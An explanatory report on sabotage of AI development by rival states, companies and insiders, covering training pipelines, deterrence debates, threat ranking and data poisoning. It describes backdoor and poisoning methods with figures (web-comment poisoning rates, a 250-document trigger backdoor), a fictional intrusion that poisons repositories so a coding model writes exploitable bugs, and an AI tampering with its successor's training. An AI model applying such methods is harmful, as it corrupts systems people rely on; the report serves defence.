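# Sabotage of AI systems by rival states and companies: detection, attribution and response

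## What counts as sabotage of an AI system

Sabotaging an AI system means deliberately damaging or degrading the system or the means of building and running it. The target can be the model or the data, chips, software, electricity and staff behind it. A rival state or company that does this mostly gains time, because a competitor whose model comes out late or weak has to repeat slow, very expensive work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The attacker may also want the attack to go unnoticed, which is a realistic hope because large models go wrong often enough on their own.

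Researchers also use "sabotage" to describe a model undermining the work its users have given it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models for this in 297 simulated research settings. In sabotage between rivals, the saboteur is a person or an organisation and the model is the target.

### How a developer builds a large model

A large language model is a neural network. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Each weight sets how strongly one node in the network acts on another, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. A copy of the weights is a copy of the model, and anyone who can change the weights can change what the model does.

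Most developers keep the details of training to themselves. An exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six models and releases their data, code, training logs and saved intermediate versions. The largest has about 375 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes.

Developers and data workers first gather text, code and images, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a format a model can learn from. Software now also generates a good part of the data. The K2 Team, for example, generated roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pre-training. The developer therefore depends at this stage on website owners, contractors and other models, many of which it does not control.

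Pre-training comes next and takes most of the computing power. At each point in a passage the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The loss measures how far those probabilities were from what the text really contained. For N tokens x₁ … x_N it is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

that is, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 41% for the right token, taking the geometric average. After each batch of text the training software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and this is one step. The largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each.

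Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Each of the K2 Team's servers holds eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors and eight network adapters, one per processor, because the chips have to exchange results at every step. Scheduling software allocates the machines, and a storage system holds the data they read and write. The building also has to supply enough power. At the rated 700 watts per chip, 10,000 H200s draw 7 megawatts before cooling.

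A run of this length will not finish without interruptions, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that step, and resumes from one when the run fails. The K2 Team saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps and copies completed ones to Amazon's cloud storage. It discards most of the older ones but usually keeps one every 5,000 steps. Checkpoints also give an investigator a dated series of the model's earlier states, provided nobody has tampered with them.

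Post-training then fits the model to particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five versions, each for a different kind of task, and merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as needing a moderate amount of computing and a great deal of labour. The people who write the examples and the scoring programs therefore have considerable influence over the finished model, and they may work for an outside contractor.

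Throughout this process, engineers test the model on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to track its progress and catch anything that has got worse. Finally, the developer deploys the model by connecting it to an interface, filters, web access and other software, and serves it to users from its own data centres or a cloud provider's. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains the model GPT-5. A saboteur can damage the system without changing the model's weights, for instance by breaking its filters.

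A few people may do many of these jobs. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Lübbering, Rutmann and colleagues, 2026) credits the same four people with a part in all five of the model's training tasks, from cluster benchmarking to emergency debugging. Two of the four also worked on the pipeline that prepared the data. A large commercial developer will divide the work more finely, but one engineer's account can still give access to several stages at once.

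### Espionage, distillation and accident

Security specialists classify attacks by which of three properties they breach. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has altered data, models or systems without authorisation, and availability means that systems work when people need them. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give an AI example of each. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, breaches integrity. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a data centre with requests until it stops responding, breaches availability.

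Sabotage is an attack on an AI system's integrity or availability, whereas espionage is an attack on confidentiality. A spy copies weights, training data or research plans and leaves the originals in working order. The developer then has to assume that a rival has its model, but it can still rely on its own copy, which it cannot do after sabotage.

Banerjee and Aarne think that availability is well protected, because an outage costs revenue at once, but that integrity gets too little attention. Availability does seem well protected for the service that customers pay for, but this is less clear for training, where a cluster that runs ten per cent slow delays the developer by weeks without losing it a customer that day. They call such attacks, in which an intruder plants bugs and inefficiencies in the training infrastructure, "quite plausible", but leave them outside the scope of their study.

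Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions, but object when a competitor does it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, later named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the core of these companies' model development and judged that the Chinese government likely knew of it. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*,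 a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, distillation is not illegal, and Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique, though they said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

Distillation, or copying a model by training on its answers, is not sabotage, whatever the right view of the practice. It leaves the copied model's weights and its owner's data and servers unchanged. One of the defences against it comes closer to sabotage. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers who suspect malicious distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the copier gains less from them. A rival that trains on these answers may end up with a weaker model, as the developer intended. But the developer has changed only its own model's outputs and has not broken into any system, so this is a marginal case at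 most.

Sabotage and accidents can do the same damage and differ only in intent. Large training runs have many accidents. While the K2 Team was pre-training its largest model, the loss jumped repeatedly, and 40 times the run went back further than the latest checkpoint, once by 4,217 steps. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from a checkpoint shortly before that point and failed at almost the same place. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. Going back another 3,500 steps got the run past it, but new trouble appeared about a thousand steps further on, and the software resumed from one checkpoint there more than forty times. A suspicious observer could take a failure that keeps recurring at one point for a planted fault. The team alleges no attack and suspects that spikes persisted so late in training because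 it held the learning rate, the setting for how far each step moves the weights, at its peak for so long.

Espionage and sabotage are different acts, but a single intrusion can serve both. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers trick employees of an AI company into giving up their credentials, take over the accounts of several pre-training engineers, and study how the company filters its training data. Up to that point they have only spied. They then fill public code repositories with material that the filters will let through, and the company's next coding model learns to write exploitable bugs into American software. The attackers never have to change a file inside the company. A developer that discovers a stolen password therefore has to find out what the thief copied, what the thief could have altered, and what the thief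 learned about its defences.

### What the attacker wants, and whether the attack shows

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity by what they do to the model. Model sabotage makes the model less capable, reliable or efficient. Model subversion makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model may slant its answers politically, write insecure code when a trigger appears, or scheme on the attacker's behalf without any trigger, though Banerjee and Aarne think current models cannot yet do the last of these. Data poisoning, which places harmful examples in a model's training data, can do either. Subversion also damages the system, since the owner no longer has the model it meant to build, so it counts as sabotage in the broad sense. But unlike an attacker who wants to leave the rival with a poor model, one who subverts a model wants the rival to be pleased with it and use it widely.

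Banerjee and Aarne think model sabotage is relatively easy to detect, because benchmarks and performance monitoring will show the drop in performance, whereas a backdoor can stay inactive through every test. They are surely right about large drops, but a small one has to stand out from the normal variation in scores, which can be considerable. Partway through the training of a smaller K2-Horizon model, its scores fell by about 28 percentage points on a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning and by about 15 on a mathematics benchmark, with no matching spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team evaluated.

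Attackers also choose whether to hide an attack. The victim of a covert attack either doesn't notice it or mistakes it for an ordinary failure and looks for an engineering fault, so it has nobody to retaliate against. To stay hidden, the attacker has to limit the damage to what an ordinary failure could explain. An overt attack, such as a missile strike on a data centre, has no such limit. It is obviously an attack, although the attacker may still deny responsibility.

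### Three questions about a disappointing model

A developer with a disappointing model has to find out whether something went wrong, whether anyone did it on purpose, and who was responsible. Disappointing results alone don't show that a rival sabotaged the model. A hypothetical case with invented numbers shows how answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

Before a large run, developers train a series of small pilot models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual form,

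L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computing, L∞ is a floor below which the loss will not fall, A is a constant, and α is the rate at which extra computing helps. Suppose that the floor is 1.50, that the largest pilot ended 0.50 above it, and that α is 0.10. The full run uses 300 times as much computing as that pilot, so the excess over the floor should shrink to 0.50 × 300^(−0.10), or about 0.28. The forecast is therefore 1.78. The finished model comes in at 1.80.

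Perhaps nothing went wrong. If the true value of α is 0.09, the same calculation gives 1.80, and the model is as good as it should be. An error in α shifts the logarithm of the excess by that error times ln 300, so small mistakes in the pilots matter more the further the developer extrapolates. Whether a miss of about 1% is unusual depends on how accurate such forecasts usually are. Marin's *About Delphi*, written by the team behind a set of openly published models, reports a forecast, registered in advance, that came within 0.2% of the final loss using 1/300 of the run's computing. A developer that could count on such accuracy would find a 1% miss alarming. But this is only one forecast, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable.

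Suppose next that the engineers load a checkpoint from halfway through, repeat the second half with a clean copy of the software, and end at 1.78. They now have good reason to think that something went wrong the first time, even though nobody knows the cause yet.

Suppose a developer compares the software from its original training run with a second copy and finds one altered setting, which made the model learn a little less from each batch. A tired engineer could have made that change by mistake. But the developer then finds that an employee corrected the setting during the run, and that within the hour someone changed it back and deleted the log entry. The developer can now conclude with fair confidence that someone acted deliberately, but it still doesn't know who.

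The change came from one engineer's account. She may have made it herself, out of a grudge or for pay. Or a thief may have used her password, perhaps choosing her account so that she would be blamed. Either of them may have acted for a rival company or a state, or for nobody else. Attribution means establishing which machines, people and sponsor are responsible, and most of the evidence for it will lie outside the training run. The developer can lock the account, restore the setting and retrain before attribution is complete. A developer may also learn of a possible attacker first, as when a government warns it that a particular foreign service has been inside its network, although nobody at the company has noticed anything wrong with the model.

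## Deciding which attackers to plan for

A developer can't protect all of its work equally well against everyone, so it has to decide which attackers to prepare for. Attackers differ in what they want, what they can reach, how skilled they are and what they lose if caught. A foreign intelligence service has skill and money but usually has to get in from outside the company, while an employee may already have all the access they need.

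Banerjee and Aarne rate four kinds of attacker that might compromise a model's integrity. They consider states the most likely to attack, because states have strategic reasons, ample money and a record of similar operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, but think terrorist organisations are less likely than states to succeed because their limited means restrict them to crude methods such as poisoning public datasets. The fourth is an AI system that has acquired its own aims and tampers with its successor's training, which they think current models probably can't do. They leave out cybercriminals because ransomware and theft pay better for less work, and their list doesn't include rival companies.

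These ratings are given in words, without numbers, and they cover backdoors and political slant as well as degradation. Banerjee and Aarne are much more doubtful about degradation alone. In a footnote, they concede that states are unlikely to spend heavily on it at the current level of AI. Their reasons are that the United States and China are not in an urgent race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, and that weapons development does not yet depend on AI. Both conditions can change quickly. States have mostly sabotaged military technology and critical infrastructure, and Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to become both and sabotage by states to follow. "Most likely" therefore means the most likely of the four, and does little to show how likely an attack is this year.

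The table below draws on their profiles of states, insiders and terrorists. The row on competing companies is a separate assessment, explained further on.

| Attacker | Motive | Access | Skill and means | Loss if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Strategic advantage, or fear of a rival's lead | Network intrusion, recruited staff, suppliers | Very high, including software flaws unknown to the maker | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, possible retaliation |
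| Competing company | Sales, investment, time to catch up | Mostly from outside, through public data, shared suppliers or former staff | High in AI, uneven in intrusion | Prosecution, damages, customers, employees |
| Insider | Grievance, ideology, recruitment by a sponsor | Direct | High, but limited to one person's knowledge and permissions | Job, career, possibly liberty |
| Terrorist organisation | Political aims, military advantage | Mostly public datasets | Moderate at best, with little money | Military retaliation or prosecution |

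Even a state has to choose its targets. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a state has a limited stock of unknown software flaws and may not want to use one on a less important target, since the victim may discover the flaw and fix it. The rows also overlap, because a state can recruit an insider and a company can act with a government's backing.

### Why a state might attack

The best-known argument that states will sabotage one another's AI projects comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. In 2025 they named the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and defend it. It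 runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to refrain from doing so, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system.
3. They therefore have a strong reason to stop such a project before it succeeds.
4. They are able to stop it, because AI development is easy to disrupt.
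5. The developing state could not protect the project in the near term without falling behind in the race.
6. Each state will therefore expect sabotage if it makes a bid for dominance, and will hold back.

Which attackers to plan for depends largely on how suddenly one state could pull ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. This might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. They add that most leading AI companies are planning for this, so governments can't safely dismiss it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, published in April 2025, are less sure that such a gap will open. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model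 if it wanted to.

Under MAIM, attacks escalate in steps. A state begins with espionage, which its intelligence services would carry out anyway, to learn how far the rival has got. It can then move to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and after that to an overt cyberattack. Beyond that, it can physically destroy data centres or widen the hostilities to other targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat physical attack as a last resort, and they want states to set out these steps in advance so that each side knows what would provoke the next one.

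Hendrycks and Khoja think defence is too costly, for several reasons. The data centres that train leading models contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could fix some of this, but only by spending time and money that it needs to stay ahead. Their claim is about the near term and is weaker for cheap measures, such as requiring two people to approve a change, than for burying a data centre.

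History gives the argument some support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the American and Israeli Stuxnet cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. All three targets were government weapons programmes. Barnett and Scher list as open questions whether states have sabotaged private companies before and whether leaders would order such attacks on AI, given that most known sabotage took place in wartime. These precedents are closer to the case of an AI company that supplies an army than to that of one that sells chatbots.

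Most of MAIM's critics dispute the conclusion that states will hold back, but steps 1 to 4 matter more to a developer. Those steps may still be true if fear of sabotage fails to keep states out of the race, and someone may then carry out the attacks that were supposed to remain threats. The objections to MAIM therefore have to be assessed both as objections to a theory of deterrence and for what they imply about the risk to a target.

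### Can a rival see what it is attacking?

A state has to recognise a rival's bid for dominance before it can sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons why this is hard. First, outsiders can count chips and data centres, but these are poor measures of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. Third, the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Fourth, spying is provocative, because an agent who checks a rival's progress can also steal its discoveries.

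According to Arnold, a state may then miss a real breakthrough or see one that doesn't exist. For example, American analysts might mistake a Chinese stockpile of chips for a push towards superintelligence when the government was preparing a national cloud computing service.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce it by verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. This is a fair defence of MAIM if states agree to the inspections, but it doesn't reassure developers. If attackers can mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance, a company may become a target without making one, and good intentions or second place in the market won't protect it.

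### Does a developer know what would provoke an attack?

Wildeford and Delaney object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because capabilities rise gradually and no single increase is the obvious moment to respond. They also note that governments now regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and MAIM requires both attitudes to change.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line, the intelligence recursion. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had objected that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, and they answer that most projections give it months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival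 has tested the threshold. If talks don't make the limits clear, Hendrycks and Khoja say, early and mild sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed one.

The power-grid example shows that a vague threat can work when the forbidden act is easy to recognise. A national blackout is obvious, but a company may automate its research so gradually that its own managers disagree about when people stopped directing it. If states use early sabotage as a warning, a company will receive that warning only by being sabotaged. A developer that is automating its research should therefore assume that it is more likely than other developers to attract a state's attention, even if no government has announced a limit.

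### What happens when a target improves its security?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that large AI projects may become very hard to sabotage covertly. Governments may protect them, and the developers may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software. A rival that could no longer get in through the network could threaten only missile strikes. If it mistook an ordinary data centre for the site of a dangerous training run, it might strike the centre and risk nuclear war.

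Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They say a state that does so anyway and refuses to negotiate will have revealed its hostile intentions, and others could then consider "sober next steps". They do not say that these steps would stop short of missiles, so protecting a project could still lead to a missile strike. Barnett and Scher say MAIM awkwardly requires security that is good enough to keep out terrorists and other private groups but poor enough to let rival states monitor and sabotage projects. They also ask whether repeated sabotage is possible at all, since each attack shows the victim which vulnerability to fix.

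No developer should try to strike that balance on its own. A weakness left open for one foreign service is also open to others, and to thieves. Better security may push a determined state towards cruder attacks, but only a few states could carry those out, and they would risk war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also observe that even states with leading cyber forces have rarely managed severe, targeted damage by cyberattack, including in wartime. This is evidence against the idea that a state can shut down a competitor's AI programme at will, but weaker evidence against small, gradual degradation, which does not require destroying anything.

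### Would fear of escalation stop an attacker?

Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the reasoning of a state considering a first strike into a formula. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. The attacker breaks even when

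πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With invented values of I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth 102 to justify a strike that works half the time, and 910 if the strike works one time in ten. Weapons that survive a first strike push π towards zero, so almost no prize is large enough to justify attacking and both sides are safer waiting. The paper argues that a race to AGI has no such second strike, so waiting is no longer safe. The state that comes second gets almost nothing, and if the winner loses control of its system, the loser is ruined too.

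MAIM proposes escaping this position by sabotaging a rival before it wins, but the saboteur must consider how the victim will respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of such a response. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, criticise a different weakness of MAIM in their RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not be a reason to halt.

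Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM rests on preemption, as in the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, and so needs neither retaliation nor attribution. A state may hesitate to start a project that someone will probably wreck, even if it could never prove who did it. They add that a rival that refuses to halt would still face higher costs and might choose less dangerous methods. They claim that, without cooperation, escalation is "unavoidable" between rational states racing to superintelligence, but that agreed steps and better communication would make it less violent. Hendrycks and Khoja thus defend MAIM as the least bad option while conceding most of what its critics fear.

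Bombing a data centre carries a much higher risk of escalation than covert damage that passes for an engineering fault, so a cautious state that wants to slow a competitor will prefer covert methods. In peacetime, an AI developer should therefore plan mainly for espionage and hidden interference. It can spread its work over several sites to survive the loss of one, but it has to rely on its government for air defence.

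War or a serious crisis would change that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. A state already at war has less to lose from an open attack. The attacker does not have to be a leader in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

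Some of the critics want governments to remove the reasons for attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and assurances alongside resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would add stability much as protected nuclear forces did in the Cold War. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives American deterrence the modest goal of making hostile acts against AI assets less frequent and less severe. It notes that private companies hold most of those assets. Even if such policies succeed, companies will have to expect some attacks.

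### Competing companies

A company has a motive to slow its competitors. Customers and investors favour whoever has the best model, so a few months' delay at one firm may be worth a great deal to another. The company would profit from its competitor's weakness without needing to collect anything from it. Banerjee and Aarne discount criminals because corrupting a model brings in little money, and that reason does not apply to companies.

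A company also has much more to lose than a state. A state caught sabotaging a rival faces sanctions and protests, but no foreign police force can close it down. A company has offices, bank accounts and managers within reach of a court. Its customers can leave, and any engineer who learns of the plan can report it. Adapting the formula for a first strike shows how much this matters. If sabotage costs K, works with probability p and comes to light with probability q, and exposure causes losses of C, the attack is worthwhile only if success would gain the company at least (K + qC)/p.

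Suppose the operation costs $10 million and works half the time, and that it has a 20% chance of being exposed, which would cost the attacking company $5 billion. To be worthwhile, a successful attack would have to gain the company more than about $2 billion, nearly all of it to cover the risk of exposure. If the chance of exposure were only 2%, $220 million would be enough. Good detection therefore protects a developer both by limiting the damage and by making an attack less worthwhile. In a market with several strong developers, the victim's other competitors also benefit from the sabotage, while the saboteur alone takes the criminal risk.

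Companies also have cheaper ways to catch up than sabotage, such as hiring a competitor's researchers, reading its papers, or copying its model through distillation. A company that is copying a competitor's model has a reason not to sabotage it, since the quality of the copy depends on the quality of the original.

No court or government appears to have publicly established that one AI company sabotaged another's models or training. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, but that possibility isn't evidence that they exist. There is a proven case in the telecoms industry. In 2019 a British court jailed Daniel Kaye, a hacker. A senior official at the Liberian operator Cellcom had paid him to knock its competitor Lonestar offline. Britain's National Crime Agency said there was no suggestion that Cellcom knew. A single manager with a budget may be more likely than a company's board to order sabotage,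 and will not weigh the risks as a board would.

The low rating for competitors applies only if they act alone. Arnold points out that leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to their government and must assist it on request. A competitor that can rely on an intelligence service for help or protection belongs with states in the ranking.

### Insiders and the ByteDance case

Insiders already have access. Banerjee and Aarne include those recruited by a foreign intelligence service, those with strong convictions and those with a personal grievance. They worry about executives, who can override security rules and explain away unusual access, and about junior researchers, who handle the data, code and weights every day and attract less notice. The threat of prison deters some insiders, but it has the least effect on those who are angry or who expect colleagues to blame a bug.

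The best-known alleged case of sabotaged model training involved an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. It later told its staff that he had written and altered code to attack his own team's training jobs during June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. By that account, the interference lasted for weeks before the company stopped it, even though the intern worked alongside the people he was harming.

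The scale of the damage and who caused it are both in dispute. Anonymous users on Chinese social media claimed that the attack had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that the attack had affected a research project but not its commercial products or large language models. The company had an interest in playing down the harm, and the anonymous users gave no evidence that outsiders could check. According to ByteDance, the former intern denied the attack after his dismissal and blamed other interns.

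In November 2024 ByteDance sued the intern in a Beijing district court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. Press coverage from that time reports the suit but no judgment, so the company's account is best treated as an allegation. Nobody has suggested that a state or a competitor was behind the interference. If ByteDance is right, an intern with ordinary permissions and a complaint about computing time was able to cause the interference, and a developer that prepares only for foreign spies would have missed him.

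### What espionage shows

Spies have reached American AI laboratories. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. According to the report, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

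These cases show that outsiders and disloyal employees have had access to confidential information, but not that anyone sabotaged a system. Reading a file and changing it often require different permissions, and the systems where staff discuss a model may be separate from those that train it. Ding's access to chip designs did not by itself let him alter a training run.

A spy's access makes later sabotage easier. But a spy who is receiving good information has a reason not to damage anything, because an investigation could expose him and end the supply. A state that relies on stolen American research would also harm itself by corrupting it. That could change if the state came to fear the competitor's lead more than it valued the secrets. Evidence of espionage should therefore raise a developer's estimate of the risk of sabotage only somewhat.

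### Ranking the threats

A developer should list specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method, because "China" or "a disgruntled employee" is too broad to rank. For each scenario, the developer should estimate how likely a successful attack is in a year, how much damage it would do, and how likely the developer is to notice in time. The likelihood of a successful attack is easier to judge by estimating separately whether someone will try and whether the attempt will work. Banerjee and Aarne give terrorists and insiders the same rating for how likely they are to try, but the two groups have very different chances of gaining access to a training cluster.

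Damage depends on detection, so it needs two estimates. Let p be the yearly probability of a successful attack, q the probability of noticing it early, E the weeks of work lost in that case, and U the weeks lost otherwise. The expected loss per year is

p × [qE + (1 − q)U].

The figures in this example are invented.

| Scenario | p | q | E | U | Expected weeks lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
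| State degrades training through a stolen account | 2% | 30% | 3 | 25 | 0.37 |
| Aggrieved employee alters training code | 4% | 70% | 2 | 12 | 0.20 |
| State openly attacks the main data centre | 0.1% | 100% | 60 | – | 0.06 |
| Competitor corrupts training covertly | 0.2% | 50% | 3 | 20 | 0.02 |

The state ranks first, even though the employee is twice as likely to succeed, because the state's attack is harder to notice. Nobody knows these probabilities well, so the developer should vary them and check whether the ranking changes. If the state's chance of success is 1% instead of 2%, the expected loss from its attack falls to 0.18 weeks and the employee ranks first, so the developer should treat the two as tied. The competitor stays last unless its chance of success is several times higher than estimated.

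In the same calculation, raising the chance of noticing the state's attack from 30% to 70% cuts the expected loss from 0.37 weeks to 0.19, about as much as halving the likelihood of the attack. Both of the leading scenarios involve changes made through a legitimate engineer's account. Requiring a second person to approve such changes would hinder both someone who has stolen the password and an engineer with a grudge, so the developer need not decide in advance which is the greater threat.

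On these figures, the developer loses an average of only 0.06 weeks of work a year to the open attack on the data centre, but a company that lost more than a year's work at once might not survive. The developer should list scenarios of that kind separately and ask whether it could recover from each one. It should review both lists when the facts behind the estimates change, for example after a government warning about an intruder, a military contract, a round of dismissals or a decision to let AI systems run more of its research.

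## How a model can be corrupted through its data and weights

An attacker who can't get into an engineer's account may still be able to corrupt a model through its training data, much of which comes from websites that anyone can contribute to. With more access, the attacker can tamper with the smaller datasets used in post-training or change the finished weights directly. More access generally gives the attacker more control over the result, but using it also tends to leave more evidence.

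### What a poisoned example does to the weights

Each training step moves the weights by the average of the changes that would lower the loss on each example. For a batch of B examples,

w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)/B,

where w stands for the weights, η is the learning rate, and g₁ to g_B are the gradients, the directions in which the loss on each example rises fastest. A poisoned example adds one term to this sum. The software treats it like any other, so the run continues normally.

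The effect of that term depends on what the other examples contain. Suppose someone plants documents claiming that Lyon is the capital of France. Thousands of ordinary documents pull the weights back towards Paris, so the false claim has little lasting effect. If the planted documents instead pair an odd string of characters with nonsense, almost nothing in the clean data corrects them, because no ordinary document contains the string. The model then learns to produce nonsense when the string appears, which is a backdoor with the string as its trigger. This is a simplification, since all the examples act on the same weights and clean training can slowly erode a backdoor. But it probably explains why it is easier to plant a hidden reaction to a rare trigger than to cause a general loss of ability.

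### Getting poison into pre-training data

Anyone can post text online, but a developer's crawler has to collect it and its filters have to let it through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would happen to text left in a website's comment section. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In a simulation, they replaced those comments with their own text. It survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the converted pages then passed the filters of Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset. Multiplying these gives

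0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of all pages. That is twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could manage that.

They did not post anything on real websites, where spam protection might have stopped them. Other developers also use different filters. Some developers use software to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

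Banerjee and Aarne similarly conclude that outsiders can easily try to poison public data but can't control whether the developer selects that data or whether it has the intended effect. They also doubt that such an indirect method could teach a model anything as complex as scheming on an attacker's behalf.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the amount of poisoned data needed to corrupt a model hardly grew with the model's size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, and the paper found that a much smaller amount was enough.

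"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports an experiment in which 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, were trained from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The measure of gibberish was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 training tokens.

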